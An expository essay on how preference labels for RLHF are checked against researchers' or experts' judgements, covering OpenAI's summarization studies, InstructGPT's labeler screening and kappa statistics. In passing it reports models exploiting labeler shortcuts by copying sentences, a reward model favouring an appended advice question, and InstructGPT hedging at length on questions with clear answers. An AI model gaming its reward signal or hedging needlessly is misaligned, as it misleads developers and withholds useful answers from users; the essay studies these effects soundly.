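# Expert and crowdworker labels as reference standards for preference data

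## Preference labels and how their quality is checked

A preference label is a person's judgement of which of two or more model responses to the same prompt is best. Companies that build large language models collect these labels in large numbers and use them to train the models, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Many labelers are paid workers with no special knowledge of the subject. To check the labels' quality, developers compare some of them with the choices of people they trust more, who may be their own staff, a specialist in the subject, or simply a larger group of workers. People disagree about which of these comparisons to trust and what to conclude when the two sets of labels differ.

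### One post, two summaries

Much of the early work on such labels comes from OpenAI, where Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. One of the posts shows what a labeler has to decide. A 20-year-old man asks for tips before his first real date, a bike ride to the beach with a woman he met at a festival a few days ago. In his own 21-word summary, he mentions a three-year relationship, the beach and his terror, and asks what to bring and what to do. A 28-word summary by one of the trained models adds that the date is tomorrow and that the pair will cycle, leaves out the earlier relationship, and tones the terror down to "a bit nervous and excited".

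Both summaries are acceptable. Someone skimming Reddit might prefer the shorter one, but someone about to offer advice might want to know about the bicycles. The labeler's choice between them is the preference label.

People who compare summaries often have to weigh brevity against coverage, and this affects the results. Stiennon and colleagues found that their models had learned to write longer summaries. After adjusting for length, the rate at which people preferred the models' summaries to the posters' own fell by about five percentage points, to about 65% for the larger of the two main models.

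Developers first use preference labels to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a higher score for the kind of response that labelers picked. They then train the language model by trial and error to produce responses that score well. Random mistakes in the labels partly cancel out in this process, but the scores reflect habits that most labelers share.

Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen response only has to beat the alternatives on the screen, all of which may be wrong. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers mark their confidence on a nine-point scale, and Lambert describes an eight-point scale in early work at Anthropic, another AI company. But developers commonly reduce such answers to a plain choice of one response over the other before they fit the reward model, which discards most of the information about how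 strong the preference was.

### Why there is no answer key

A computer can check the responses to some prompts. Lambert's examples are a mathematics problem with a correct answer and a poem in which every sentence must start with the letter g. The beach summaries can't be checked this way. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, which describes an earlier OpenAI experiment, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) warned that their comparisons had no "unambiguous ground truth", especially when the outputs were similar, as they were in a large part of the training data.

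Written instructions narrow the range of defensible answers but still leave more than one. Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to consider essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style, giving more weight to qualities nearer the top of the list. In the same document, they acknowledged that there were no hard rules for trading off these qualities and that labelers would learn to do so through practice and feedback.

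Cost is the other obstacle, because labeling every comparison twice would halve the number of comparisons a budget can buy. Most comparisons therefore get exactly one label, and nobody knows whether a second labeler would have made the same choice. Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their queries to five labelers each. Stiennon and colleagues drew 10 to 20% of each labeler's questions from a shared pool and otherwise usually collected one label per comparison.

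If the labelers whose choices trained a model also evaluate it, their high ratings show that the model has learned to please them, but not that their judgment was good. Ziegler and colleagues called this practice "perilous". Developers also need some labels from people outside that group.

### Who supplies the reference standard

The reference standard is the set of outside labels that developers treat as correct when they score everyone else's. Three groups have supplied these labels. Researchers, who design the system or write the labeling instructions, can label a sample themselves and see how often the workers agree with them. Domain experts have professional training in the subject of the response, so physicians judge medical answers and programmers judge code. The third group is ordinary people, either users or other crowdworkers, whose most common choice on an item (the modal label)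 serves as the standard. On Arena, a public website, users compare answers from two models and vote for one or declare a tie.

Which group's labels should serve as the reference standard depends on the labelers' role, which developers rarely state. Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. Labelers may stand in for designers who lack the time to judge every case, provide evidence about facts or the community's views, or decide with some authority of their own as representatives of the public. An answer key written by the designers suits the first role well but the third poorly, because a representative who disagrees with the designers has not made a mistake.

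The term "crowdworker" covers both people who do small tasks anonymously on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and the contractors in OpenAI's studies, whom the company's papers call labelers. The difference matters when reading the studies. Stiennon and colleagues hired their labelers through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling firms, Scale and Lionbridge, and paid them by the hour. New recruits received paid training, with immediate feedback on some comparisons, and later had a chat room, office hours and occasional video calls to discuss hard cases. Of the 21 who answered a survey, about 85% had a university degree. A year earlier, Ziegler and colleagues had less direct contact with their labelers, sending queries to Scale with written instructions and about 100 example comparisons. According to Lambert, professional workforces now produce the preference data for the most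 popular models.

All these labelers are crowdworkers in the sense that nobody hired them for their subject knowledge. But the researchers in the 2020 study taught their labelers what to look for, so the labelers' high agreement with researchers is weak evidence of how untrained platform workers would do.

### Agreement rates and kappa

The usual measure of label quality is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two people choose the same response. Computing it requires some decisions. Stiennon and colleagues, for instance, ignored the labelers' confidence and dropped every comparison on which either side had no preference, which removes some of the closest calls and so probably raises the rate.

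A raw rate has a more basic flaw: two people who never read the responses would still agree some of the time. With two options they would match on half of the items, and with four on a quarter. The standard remedy subtracts this chance agreement and divides by the most that anybody could have gained over it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The result, kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative for anything worse.

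OpenAI's two summarization studies supply a pair of cases. In the later one labelers and researchers agreed on about 73% of two-way choices, which gives (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46. In the earlier one they agreed on 46% of four-way choices, which gives (0.46 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.28. (That the first kappa and the second raw rate share their digits is a coincidence.)

Much of the 27-point gap between 73% agreement on a two-way choice and 46% on a four-way choice comes from the number of options. The four-way rate corresponds to a kappa of 0.28. Two people with that kappa on a two-way choice would agree on 64% of items (0.50 + 0.28 × 0.50), so the change of format alone accounts for 18 of the 27 points. Similarly, a four-way rate of 60% and a two-way rate of 73% have nearly equal kappas, 0.47 and 0.46.

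Kappa corrects only for the agreement expected from blind guessing, so it does not make the two formats fully comparable either. Two people agree on the best of four only if both put the same response above three others instead of one, so equally careful labelers will tend to get a lower kappa on the four-way task. Sampling error adds uncertainty. Stiennon and colleagues report a standard error of three points on their 73% agreement, which becomes 0.06 on kappa because the formula divides by one half. Agreement probably improved between the two studies, but the gap between 0.28 and 0.46 is a poor measure of how much.

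The sums above set chance agreement at one over the number of options, and statisticians call the resulting coefficient S. Cohen's kappa, the more common form, estimates chance agreement from how often each person used each option. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives an example in which two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information and agree on 70 of them. S is 0.40. Kappa is lower, at 0.35, because one person labeled 30 of the utterances as statements and the other labeled 40, which raises chance agreement to 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54. The difference is much larger when most items fall in one category. If both people put 95% of the items in one category, chance agreement is 90.5%, so an observed rate of 90% is below chance.

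With two-way preference labels, the two coefficients should be nearly equal if the responses appear in random order. A labeler who picks the left-hand response half the time will match a guessing partner on half the items, even if the partner favors one side.

Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, reports that computational linguists have mostly settled on accepting kappa values above 0.8 as reliable. Both OpenAI figures are far below that threshold. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, cautions that no such threshold is universally accepted. A low value can come from real ambiguity in the material as well as from poor instructions or training.

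### Reliability and validity

Agreement is evidence of reliability, which is how closely repeated or independent labels of the same item match. It does not establish validity, which is how well a label measures what its users want it to measure. For example, two labelers might compare two answers about whether a patient can combine two medicines, one hesitant and correct, the other fluent, confident and wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a preference for fluent wrong answers among the common sources of error in preference data. If both labelers share this preference, they will agree on this item and every item like it. Their labels will be perfectly reliable, but a patient who relied on them would choose the wrong answer. Artstein and Poesio make the same point about two witnesses who share a prejudice.

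Preference labels are harder to check because part of what they measure is in the labeler's mind. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies three assumptions behind the usual practice: each person has a preference over the responses, the labeling task captures it, and combining the labels of people who disagree recovers the true signal. Agreement can be high even when the first assumption is false, because people with no real preference may all use the same cue, such as length.

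Disagreement among labelers is no easier to interpret. Stiennon and colleagues give an example, chosen to illustrate the difficulty, in which seven labelers compared two summaries of a woman's account of planning her wedding. She writes that she feels anxious about shopping for a dress without a mother at her side, that she might cry and offend her future mother-in-law, and that her bridal party is hard to get together. Four labelers chose the first summary, which covers both the dress and the bridal party but describes her as unsure whether to try on dresses at all, something she never quite says. Three chose the second, which is accurate but covers only her fear of crying and giving offense.

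A careful reader could settle whether the woman expressed doubts about trying on dresses, and a labeler who missed the discrepancy made a mistake. But two people who noticed everything could still disagree about how much a small inaccuracy should count against a large omission. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research on language data that traces such disagreements to ambiguity, interpretation and differences in values, as well as to error. The label doesn't record the reason for the choice, so when a crowdworker and the expert pick different summaries, the labels alone don't show whether the crowdworker made an error or another acceptable judgement.

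## The researchers' own judgement as the standard: OpenAI's summarization studies

When a labeler and a researcher choose different summaries, the simplest rule is to treat the researcher as right, and Stiennon and colleagues openly did so. They defined their task as producing short summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments", and hired labelers because they could not make all the comparisons themselves. They judged a summary by how faithfully it conveys the post to someone who can read only the summary.

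On this view, a labeler substitutes for a busy researcher, a role Coyne calls extension, and the correct label is the one the researcher would have given. The researchers' use of the word "accuracy" fits this view, because they measure a labeler's accuracy by how often the labeler picks the summary that a researcher prefers.

The rule makes practical sense because the project was meant to test whether human feedback can make a model do what its designers want, and such a test needs a fixed target. If each labeler followed their own idea of a good summary and the model turned out badly, nobody could tell whether the method had failed or the labelers had wanted something else. Six of the nine authors had run into this problem a year earlier while working on the 2019 experiment.

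### The labelers who rewarded copying

In that experiment Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on four tasks. Two were style tasks, in which the model had to continue a passage of fiction either in a positive, happy way or with vivid physical description. About 5,000 comparisons were enough for each of these. The other two tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and summarizing news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. For these the researchers collected up to 60,000 comparisons, each a choice of the best of four summaries.

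The summarization models learned to copy. The main model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Its copying was somewhat selective. Its summaries began with the post's first three words for 28% of all Reddit posts, but for only 0.2% of posts that opened with a greeting such as "hi" or "hey".

For 1,024 texts from each dataset, three labelers chose between the trained model's summary and one that a person had written. The majority picked the model's summary for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. Copying the first three sentences of the text, which involves no learning, beat the human-written summaries 97% of the time on Reddit and 89% on news. It also beat the trained model, by 55% to 45% on Reddit and 60% to 40% on news.

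The researchers offered two explanations. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. They had asked labelers to penalize inaccurate summaries and had said nothing about copying, so a labeler who chose an accurate copied sentence over a fluent but false one was following the instructions. When the researchers checked summaries of 30 texts from each dataset themselves, they found that the copying model had made only supported statements in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries. A model trained on human-written summaries did so in only 8 and 19. Its errors often came from swapping names or running unrelated sentences together.

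That does not explain why labelers also preferred copied sentences to the summaries people had written. The researchers saw a "mismatch" between the quality they wanted and what the labelers were evaluating. They suspected the labelers were taking a shortcut, since a labeler can check for copied text very quickly. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a post announcing the work, describes the suspected rule as "if the summary copies, then select it". In the post, the researchers also disagreed with the labelers more bluntly than in the paper, saying they found the human-written summaries accurate and better at capturing the overall message.

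The quality checks could easily have missed such a shortcut, because they mostly compared labelers with other labelers. Scale, the labeling firm, first taught the task to a few trusted workers. It collected items on which several of them agreed, mixed these in with the real questions, and removed freelancers who did poorly on them. It only sometimes compared labels with a small number made by the researchers. These checks would not have caught a rule of thumb that the trusted workers shared. Labels also had to come back within about 30 minutes, because the researchers kept retraining the reward model while the language model was learning. A careless worker's labels could therefore reach the reward model before Scale had identified the worker. OpenAI reported that the team often discovered a fall in label quality only after a training run had finished.

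### Authors and labelers in 2019

After collecting the data, Ziegler and colleagues measured how much the labelers' choices differed from their own. They sampled 100 of the queries that five labelers had each answered, using only responses from the model before training, and two authors labeled all 100. They did this for the sentiment task, where labelers chose the happiest continuation, and for the Reddit summaries.

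| Who chose the same response as best of four | Sentiment | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two people choosing at random | 25% | 25% |
| Two labelers | 38 ± 2% | 46 ± 2% |
| An author and a labeler | 44 ± 5% | 38 ± 5% |
| Two authors | 62 ± 5% | 61 ± 5% |

The researchers concluded that the labels carried significant information but were lower in quality than the data they had labeled by hand.

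The paper's main text gives 38% and 46% as the rates of agreement between authors and labelers, but its table gives them as the rates between pairs of labelers. One of the two must be a mistake, and it is unclear from the paper which. The discrepancy matters for the Reddit summaries, where 46% corresponds to a kappa of 0.28 (the value given earlier for the 2019 study) and 38% to only 0.17. In either version, two authors agreed with each other far more often than a labeler agreed with an author.

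If the table is right, labelers agreed with one another about Reddit summaries more often than they agreed with the authors, as we would expect if they shared a rule of thumb that the authors didn't use. On sentiment, they agreed with the authors more often than with one another, which looks more like different labelers making different mistakes. I would not rely on either pattern, because the differences are small compared with the margins of error and change direction if the main text is right.

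 The 100 queries also say little about copying, because fewer than 4% of the untrained model's sentences on Reddit posts were copies.

The researchers' own labels were central to the project, but the team published very few of them. They routinely labeled outputs to check a model's progress, since they knew that they would at least attempt the task honestly. But they were "epistemically uneasy" about publishing the results, and the only model evaluation of their own that they reported was the count of accurate summaries, so no published figure supports their claim that the human-written summaries were better. The claim is more credible because it went against their own model, which they had a motive to grade generously.

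Ziegler and colleagues also doubted that labelers should be asked to choose the best of four summaries. When all four have defects, a labeler has to decide which defect matters most, and even the researchers found this hard to do consistently. They suggested asking people to describe or correct a summary's defects instead. Two people who disagree about which defect is worst may still agree that both are real.

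### Training labelers to agree

Stiennon and colleagues kept the comparison format but reduced the choice from four summaries to two. They switched to sending out comparisons in large batches and retraining the models between batches, which left time to inspect the labels. They also took over quality control themselves because, according to OpenAI's post about the project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the earlier labelers had often given high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were average. This time the company hired about 80 contractors and carefully explained its own definition of quality to them.

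The researchers first made many comparisons themselves. They then hired a few labelers to do the same and discussed disagreements with them before drafting instructions for everyone else. So those few labelers had some influence on the standard before it was settled.

During training, recruits learned which summary the researchers had chosen in some of the comparisons, and why. The researchers kept the recruits who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough, but they do not report either threshold.

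In the main phase, labelers read each summary and wrote down what they took it to mean before they saw the post. This put them in the position of the intended reader, who has only the summary, and exposed ambiguous wording that someone who already knew the story would have overlooked. They then read the post and marked a preference on the nine-point confidence scale. Questions from the shared pool let the researchers compare labelers and show them the cases on which they had differed.

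The researchers occasionally labeled comparisons themselves, which gave them an agreement rate for each labeler. They also used these labels to set a confidence threshold for each labeler, above which they expected the labeler's choices to match their own 80% of the time on average. A labeler who thought much as they did might reach 80% even with mildly confident answers. When choosing among candidate reward models, the researchers tested them only on labels above these thresholds. Their judgement therefore influenced which reward model they used as well as who did the labeling.

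The researchers kept good labelers for the length of the project and fired the lowest performers. Collecting the training data took thousands of hours of labelers' time and a significant amount of the researchers' time. OpenAI later used agreement with researchers to screen labelers for InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions.

### Agreement in the 2020 study

The agreement rates in the paper come from several sets of comparisons. The "baseline" in the table is a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained only to imitate human-written summaries. The researchers labeled more comparisons between two of its summaries than comparisons of any other kind.

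| Who agreed | On which comparisons | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler and researcher | Two summaries by the baseline | 77 ± 2% |
| Two researchers | Two summaries by the baseline | 73 ± 4% |
| Labeler and researcher | Reward model's training data, averaged over all workers by volume | 73 ± 3% |
| Two labelers | Reward model's training data | 72% |
| One labeler and a researcher | Training data with enough shared labels | 72% |
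| Modal label of three labelers and a researcher | Training data with enough shared labels | 77% |
| Labeler and researcher | Final evaluation against the posters' own summaries | 73 ± 3% |
| Two labelers | Final evaluation against the posters' own summaries | 73 ± 2% |
| Labeler and researcher | From the hardest comparisons and weakest labelers to the easiest and best | about 65% to 85% |
| Two researchers | From the hardest comparisons to the easiest | about 65% to 80% |
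| Two researchers | Comparisons they had discussed with each other | about 95% |

Stiennon and colleagues present the first two rows as their main result. These rows suggest that labelers could predict a researcher's choice about as well as another researcher could. The four-point difference is within sampling error, so it does not show that labelers were better.

The second row shows a problem with using the researchers' judgement as the standard. If two researchers choose different summaries in more than a quarter of cases, the right answer in those cases depends on whose choice is used as the reference. The paper attributes much of this disagreement to difficult, subjective comparisons.

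The 95% figure shows that researchers could nearly always reach a common answer by talking. In some conversations one researcher must have pointed out details the other had missed, and in others one may have given way on a matter of taste. A joint answer is a more stable standard than one researcher's first choice, but it takes at least two researchers and a conversation for every comparison. The researchers had far too little time for that, and they had hired labelers because they were short of time.

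Agreement also fell as the summaries became more alike. Researchers agreed about 80% of the time when one summary came from a model that imitated human summaries and the other came from the original poster. They agreed only about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same model after training on feedback. Developers who keep improving a model this way will collect more and more comparisons of the second kind, where their own standard is least clear.

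Taking the most common choice of three labelers, instead of a single labeler's choice, raised agreement with a researcher from 72% to 77%. On the baseline comparisons, groups of at least three labelers matched a researcher 84% of the time, more often than another researcher did. The improvement suggests that a good part of the disagreement between labelers and researchers was individual error or uncertainty. If the labelers had disagreed mainly because they shared a different idea of quality, pooling their votes would have reinforced that idea.

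The researchers nevertheless collected just one label for most comparisons. They tried to clean the data by removing low-confidence labels, but the reward model did worse without them, even though they were less useful than confident ones. Excluding the workers who agreed least often with the researchers did not help either.

One likely reason is that every filter also removes data, although the loss should have been modest. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points. If discarding half of the labels would lower accuracy by roughly that much, the benefit of the cleaner labels must have been small. The researchers had already turned away recruits who disagreed with them too often and fired the weakest of those they hired, so the test compared only adequate labelers with good ones. It does not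 show that the training and screening were unnecessary.

### Whether the labelers' taste had changed

The main 2019 model mostly copied whole sentences, but the 2020 models did not. In the larger feedback-trained model's summaries of Reddit posts, 46% of word pairs also appeared in order in the post, compared with 49% for a model of the same size trained only to imitate human summaries.

The researchers had changed other things besides the training of the labelers. They started from models that had already learned to imitate human summaries, whereas the copying model of 2019 had not. Ziegler and colleagues had also tried that starting point with the old labelers, and the resulting model copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit posts. The different starting point could therefore account for most of the improvement, regardless of what the labelers preferred.

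The labelers' choices are better evidence. In 2019, labelers preferred a post's first three sentences to the poster's own summary almost every time. Stiennon and colleagues report that simple copying did poorly with their labelers on Reddit posts. When these labelers compared two summaries from the baseline, they chose the one with more copied text 58% of the time. The researchers who had trained them did so 62% of the time, so the labelers did not favor copying more than the researchers did. Part of the difference from 2019 may come from the data, since the later team removed very short, very long, and some other poor human summaries.

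### Labelers chosen for agreeing

The 2020 agreement figures are partly circular. The researchers showed recruits which summaries they would have chosen, turned away those who agreed with them too rarely, and then reported how often the remaining labelers agreed with them.

If the researchers prefer the accurate but narrow summary in the example of the woman anxious about shopping for a wedding dress, a recruit who prefers the broader one learns that she chose wrongly. She can adopt the researchers' weighting, or keep her own and risk losing the work. Either way, the agreement rate among the remaining labelers goes up, and it would go up just as much if the researchers' weighting were bad.

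Using the researchers' judgement both to guide labelers and to check their labels is reasonable under the researchers' definition of the task. If a good summary is one they would choose, they should measure how often labelers agree with them. The copying models showed what can happen without that agreement. Checking labels against the same standard used to guide the labelers still reveals whether they have drifted from it.

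But Stiennon and colleagues also use the agreement figures to support a broader claim. They list monitoring agreement among the checks they made to ensure that the labelers' preferences "reflect a real quality difference". Agreement with the researchers can establish that only if the researchers are good judges of summaries, which the study did not test. Labelers from the same workforce also judged the finished models, and the study again checked their judgements against those of researchers, with whom they agreed 73% of the time. The finding that people prefer the models' summaries to the posters' own therefore comes from people who had learned one team's idea of a good summary.

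According to OpenAI, the models wrote longer summaries because the labelers tended to prefer them. On the baseline comparisons, labelers chose the longer summary 54% of the time and researchers about 55%. If this slight preference for length is a bias, comparing labelers with researchers cannot reveal it.

None of the four reviewers at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, raised the problem in their reviews of *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), as the conference lists the paper. One reviewer calls the comparison of the two agreement rates useful for judging label quality. Another objects that a close relationship with labelers "cannot be a good contribution", which is a complaint about novelty.

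Some of the study's other tests avoid this circularity because their answers don't depend on anybody's taste. In one, the researchers reversed the roles of the people in a summary, which makes it false. The larger reward model scored the original above the altered version 97% of the time, and the smaller one 93%, so the labels had taught both models something about accuracy. The models did less well on a second test, in which the researchers added "What should I do?" to the end of human-written summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people are not looking for advice. The smaller model scored the version with the question higher about two thirds of the time, and the larger one about a quarter of the time. Many posts elsewhere in the data do ask for advice, and the smaller model had apparently learned to reward the question wherever it appeared.

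Two further comparisons would have helped. Labelers who had read the instructions but never seen the researchers' choices would have shown how much of the agreement came from the training. People outside the project could also have answered questions about the posts after reading only the summaries. Their answers would have tested the researchers' choices against the researchers' own criterion of faithfulness to a reader who has only the summary.

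### Where the researchers gave way

The labelers seem to have persuaded the researchers on one question. The 2020 labelers, like those of 2019, preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary. They gave the opening sentences an average score of 6.2 out of 7 and the summaries 5.5. The earlier team had taken this preference as a sign of a shortcut. To investigate it, Stiennon and colleagues looked at 143 comparisons, found 20 in which a labeler had scored the opening sentences at least three points higher, and read the labelers' explanations.

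The explanations made sense to the researchers. Thirteen of the 20 human-written summaries left out a key point, probably because the news sites had written them for readers who had already seen the headline. Ten contained information that was not in the article. The researchers concluded that the labelers had judged reasonably and that treating these summaries as a model of quality was potentially a mistake.

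The earlier researchers may still have been right about their own labelers, who worked faster and under looser supervision and could have reached a defensible answer without much effort. But they were wrong to describe the human-written summaries as accurate, since many of the news summaries were not. The labelers' reasons exposed this error. Without them, a lower agreement rate would have counted against the labelers.

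Stiennon and colleagues considered it fairly straightforward to decide what makes a good summary, but they warned that researchers' labels are probably not an appropriate "gold standard" for tasks where people might disagree about how a model should behave. For those tasks, they recommended that people from the groups a model affects help define good behavior and work as labelers. OpenAI repeated this advice in its post and added that training on human feedback is not a method for deciding how a model ought to behave.

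The researchers disagreed with one another on 27% of the baseline comparisons in the task they called straightforward, so the line between the two kinds of task is less clear than this suggests. The advice would also require a different hiring procedure, because under the one they used, a labeler hired for a different point of view would score as inaccurate whenever that point of view affected the choice, and might not pass onboarding.

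## Labeler screening and agreement in InstructGPT

OpenAI soon had a project in which people were likely to disagree about how the model should behave. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained versions of GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to carry out whatever request a customer typed in, and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

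### From summaries to customers' requests

Most of the prompts came from customers using an early InstructGPT model on the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models. Labelers sorted the prompts by purpose. Nearly half (45.6%) were requests for a piece of writing, 12.4% were open questions and 11.2% were requests for ideas. Summarization, the only task in the 2020 study, made up 4.2%. The researchers also wrote illustrative prompts to resemble the real ones, including a request for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career and another for a story about a bear that goes to the beach, befriends a seal and returns home.

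The researchers asked labelers to infer what the customer wanted, skip prompts that were too unclear, and judge whether responses were helpful, truthful and harmless. They couldn't rely on a definition of a good summary, which is little help in judging other kinds of writing, such as a story about a bear.

For each prompt, a labeler ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking contains one comparison for every pair of responses, so four responses yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36. This is an efficient way to collect comparisons, but they are not independent, because a labeler who misunderstands what the customer wanted may get many of the 36 wrong.

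The three criteria can conflict, and Ouyang and colleagues changed their order of importance during the project. While labelers were producing training data, helpfulness to the customer came first. For the final evaluations, the researchers put truthfulness and harmlessness first, explaining that these were what they really cared about. In one published sample, the model responds to a question about stealing from a grocery store with practical tips. A labeler had reason to rank those tips above a refusal during training and below it during the final evaluations, and each ranking would be correct under the instructions in force at the time.

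### The screening test

The researchers hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale. They wanted people who would notice harmful text and were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups, because some prompts touched on controversial subjects. Candidates took a four-part test.

In one part of the screening, candidates flagged sensitive text, defined as anything likely to arouse strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual, violent, judgmental or political material. The researchers had labeled the same prompts and responses, and looked for about 75% agreement with their own labels. The difficulty of reaching that level depends on how much of the material was sensitive, which they do not report. If one item in five was sensitive, a candidate who flagged nothing would have agreed with the researchers on 80% of the items.

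Candidates also ranked several responses to customers' prompts by overall quality, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own. The cut-off was again about 75%. If that is the share of pairs placed in the same order, and guessing would get half of them right, kappa is 0.50. Two researchers in the 2020 study agreed on 73% of one set of summary comparisons, so a typical researcher might have narrowly failed a test of similar difficulty. However, it is not known how the researchers chose the test rankings, which may have been easier.

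In a writing exercise, candidates answered a few sensitive prompts that called for nuance. The researchers graded each answer from 1 to 7 and looked for an average of about 6. Writing mattered because labelers also wrote example answers, which the researchers used to train the model before they collected any rankings.

In the last part, candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they were comfortable identifying sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire people by demographic group, so the researchers used the answers to assemble a team that could collectively recognize such speech in many areas. They do not describe checking whether the answers were accurate.

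All the cut-offs were soft. The researchers made the final choice subjectively from anonymized results, and they do not report how many people applied or what the successful candidates scored. The 75% is therefore a target for recruits, not a measurement of how often the people they hired agreed with researchers.

Three of the four parts of the screening used the researchers' judgement as the reference standard. In the flagging exercise, for example, a candidate would lower her score by flagging an insult to her own community that the researchers had missed.

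The test did not measure subject knowledge. The researchers generally told labelers to skip items that required expertise they lacked, although Ouyang and colleagues mention that some used a translation service to judge simple instructions in languages they did not speak. Skipping works only if labelers recognize that they lack the expertise. They will notice when they can't read a language, but they may not notice when a fluent answer about medicine is wrong. For high-stakes areas such as medical and legal advice, the evaluation instructions told labelers not to prefer a more helpful answer if it was even slightly less truthful, which they could do only if they could tell which answer was more truthful.

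### Agreement with and without screening

The researchers hired a second group of labelers through the same firms. These "held-out" labelers took no screening test and produced none of the training data. The researchers used them mainly to test whether people other than the training labelers would also prefer InstructGPT, which partly addresses Ziegler and colleagues' worry about having the same people train and evaluate a model.

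The training labelers agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, and the held-out labelers 77.3 ± 1.3%. For a two-way choice, these rates correspond to kappas of about 0.45 and 0.55. The conversion is approximate because labelers could mark responses as tied and the researchers do not explain how they counted ties.

The 4.7-point difference is probably not due to sampling error. Ouyang and colleagues state that the error bars throughout the paper are 95% confidence intervals. If the ranges above are too, the gap is more than twice the margin of error on the difference. But comparisons from the same ranking are related, and if the ranges were calculated without accounting for this, the true margins are wider.

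The gap may come from the material each group compared, so it does not show that the screening was useless or harmful. The researchers do not specify which comparisons each rate covers. The held-out labelers evaluated finished models, including the original GPT-3, which often failed to attempt the task. In one example, selected to illustrate the difference, both models were given a prompt in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more suggestions for stories, while InstructGPT began telling the story. Nearly everyone will rank that pair the same way. If the training labelers' rate comes mostly from training data, where the responses came from more similar models, their task was harder. In the 2020 study, researchers' agreement with one another varied by about 15 points between the easiest and hardest comparisons, three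 times the gap here.

The instructions may also have differed. Labelers prioritized helpfulness when labeling training data, and prioritizing truthfulness and harmlessness instead might be easier or harder to do consistently.

Another possibility is that the screening lowered agreement. The researchers deliberately selected people who noticed sensitive material and who together knew about many different groups. Such labelers may find more to disagree about in a response.

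The unscreened, held-out labelers agreed with each other 77% of the time, which rules out widespread guessing or careless labeling unless they happened to share a shortcut. To find out what the screening contributed, the researchers would have had to give screened and unscreened labelers the same comparisons and score them against the same reference. They could have done this by giving the screening test to the held-out labelers after hiring them.

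### The missing comparison with researchers

Both agreement rates are between labelers. Ouyang and colleagues call them "quite high" and compare them with the 73 ± 4% agreement between two researchers in the 2020 summarization study. They report no agreement rate between labelers and researchers, or between two researchers, on InstructGPT's training or evaluation data, so the paper provides no measure of the gap between experts and crowdworkers on its own task.

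The borrowed figure is a poor substitute for comparing the new labelers with researchers directly, as the 2020 team had done with its own labelers. It measures how often researchers agreed about pairs of summaries written by one small model, whereas the new labelers ranked stories, advice and answers to factual questions. Even on the same task, two groups can each agree internally 73% of the time while preferring different outputs.

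Ouyang and colleagues could have made such a comparison. They mention that researchers labeled data in the same interface as the labelers, and they had scored every candidate against researchers' rankings during hiring. Someone who cites InstructGPT as evidence that crowdworkers match experts is relying on a hiring threshold and an agreement rate from another study.

### Predicting labelers the reward model had not seen

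In a second test, the researchers checked whether the reward model had learned the habits of particular labelers. They divided the training labelers into five groups with roughly equal amounts of data. They trained a reward model on four of the groups and measured how often it predicted the fifth group's choices, then repeated this so that each group was left out once. They trained each model three times from different random starting points to average out random variation.

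The models predicted the choices of labelers in the left-out group 69.6 ± 0.9% of the time, compared with 72.4 ± 0.4% for labelers whose data they had trained on. Guessing would give 50%, so the models' advantage over chance was about seven eighths as large for the left-out group (19.6 points versus 22.4).

The reward model predicted a labeler's choice 72.4% of the time, about as well as another labeler would have, since two training labelers agreed only 72.6% of the time. Its remaining errors may therefore be due as much to inconsistent labels as to the model.

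The loss of 2.8 points is small but seems real. Some of it presumably reflects personal taste, but the instructions may also have contributed, since the researchers revised them during the project and groups that labeled at different times could have followed different versions.

The result is good evidence that the model had not merely memorized what a few prolific labelers liked. That was a reasonable worry because the team was so small. The reward model's training data included about 33,000 prompts, or more than 800 rankings per person if 40 people shared them equally.

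But all five groups had passed the same screening test, received the same guidance and asked questions in the same chat room. A preference they had all picked up from the researchers would carry over fully from four groups to the fifth, whether or not it was a good one.

One instruction to InstructGPT's labelers may have raised their agreement while making some of the model's answers worse. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT sometimes hedges at length over questions with a fairly clear answer. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it responded that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed factors such as the weight and density of the cannonball. The researchers suspect that this habit comes partly from their instruction to reward "epistemic humility", meaning that a response should admit uncertainty. Labelers who followed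 the instruction too faithfully would have agreed with one another, and a reward model trained on some of them would have predicted the preferences of the rest, so both of the paper's reliability figures would have gone up.

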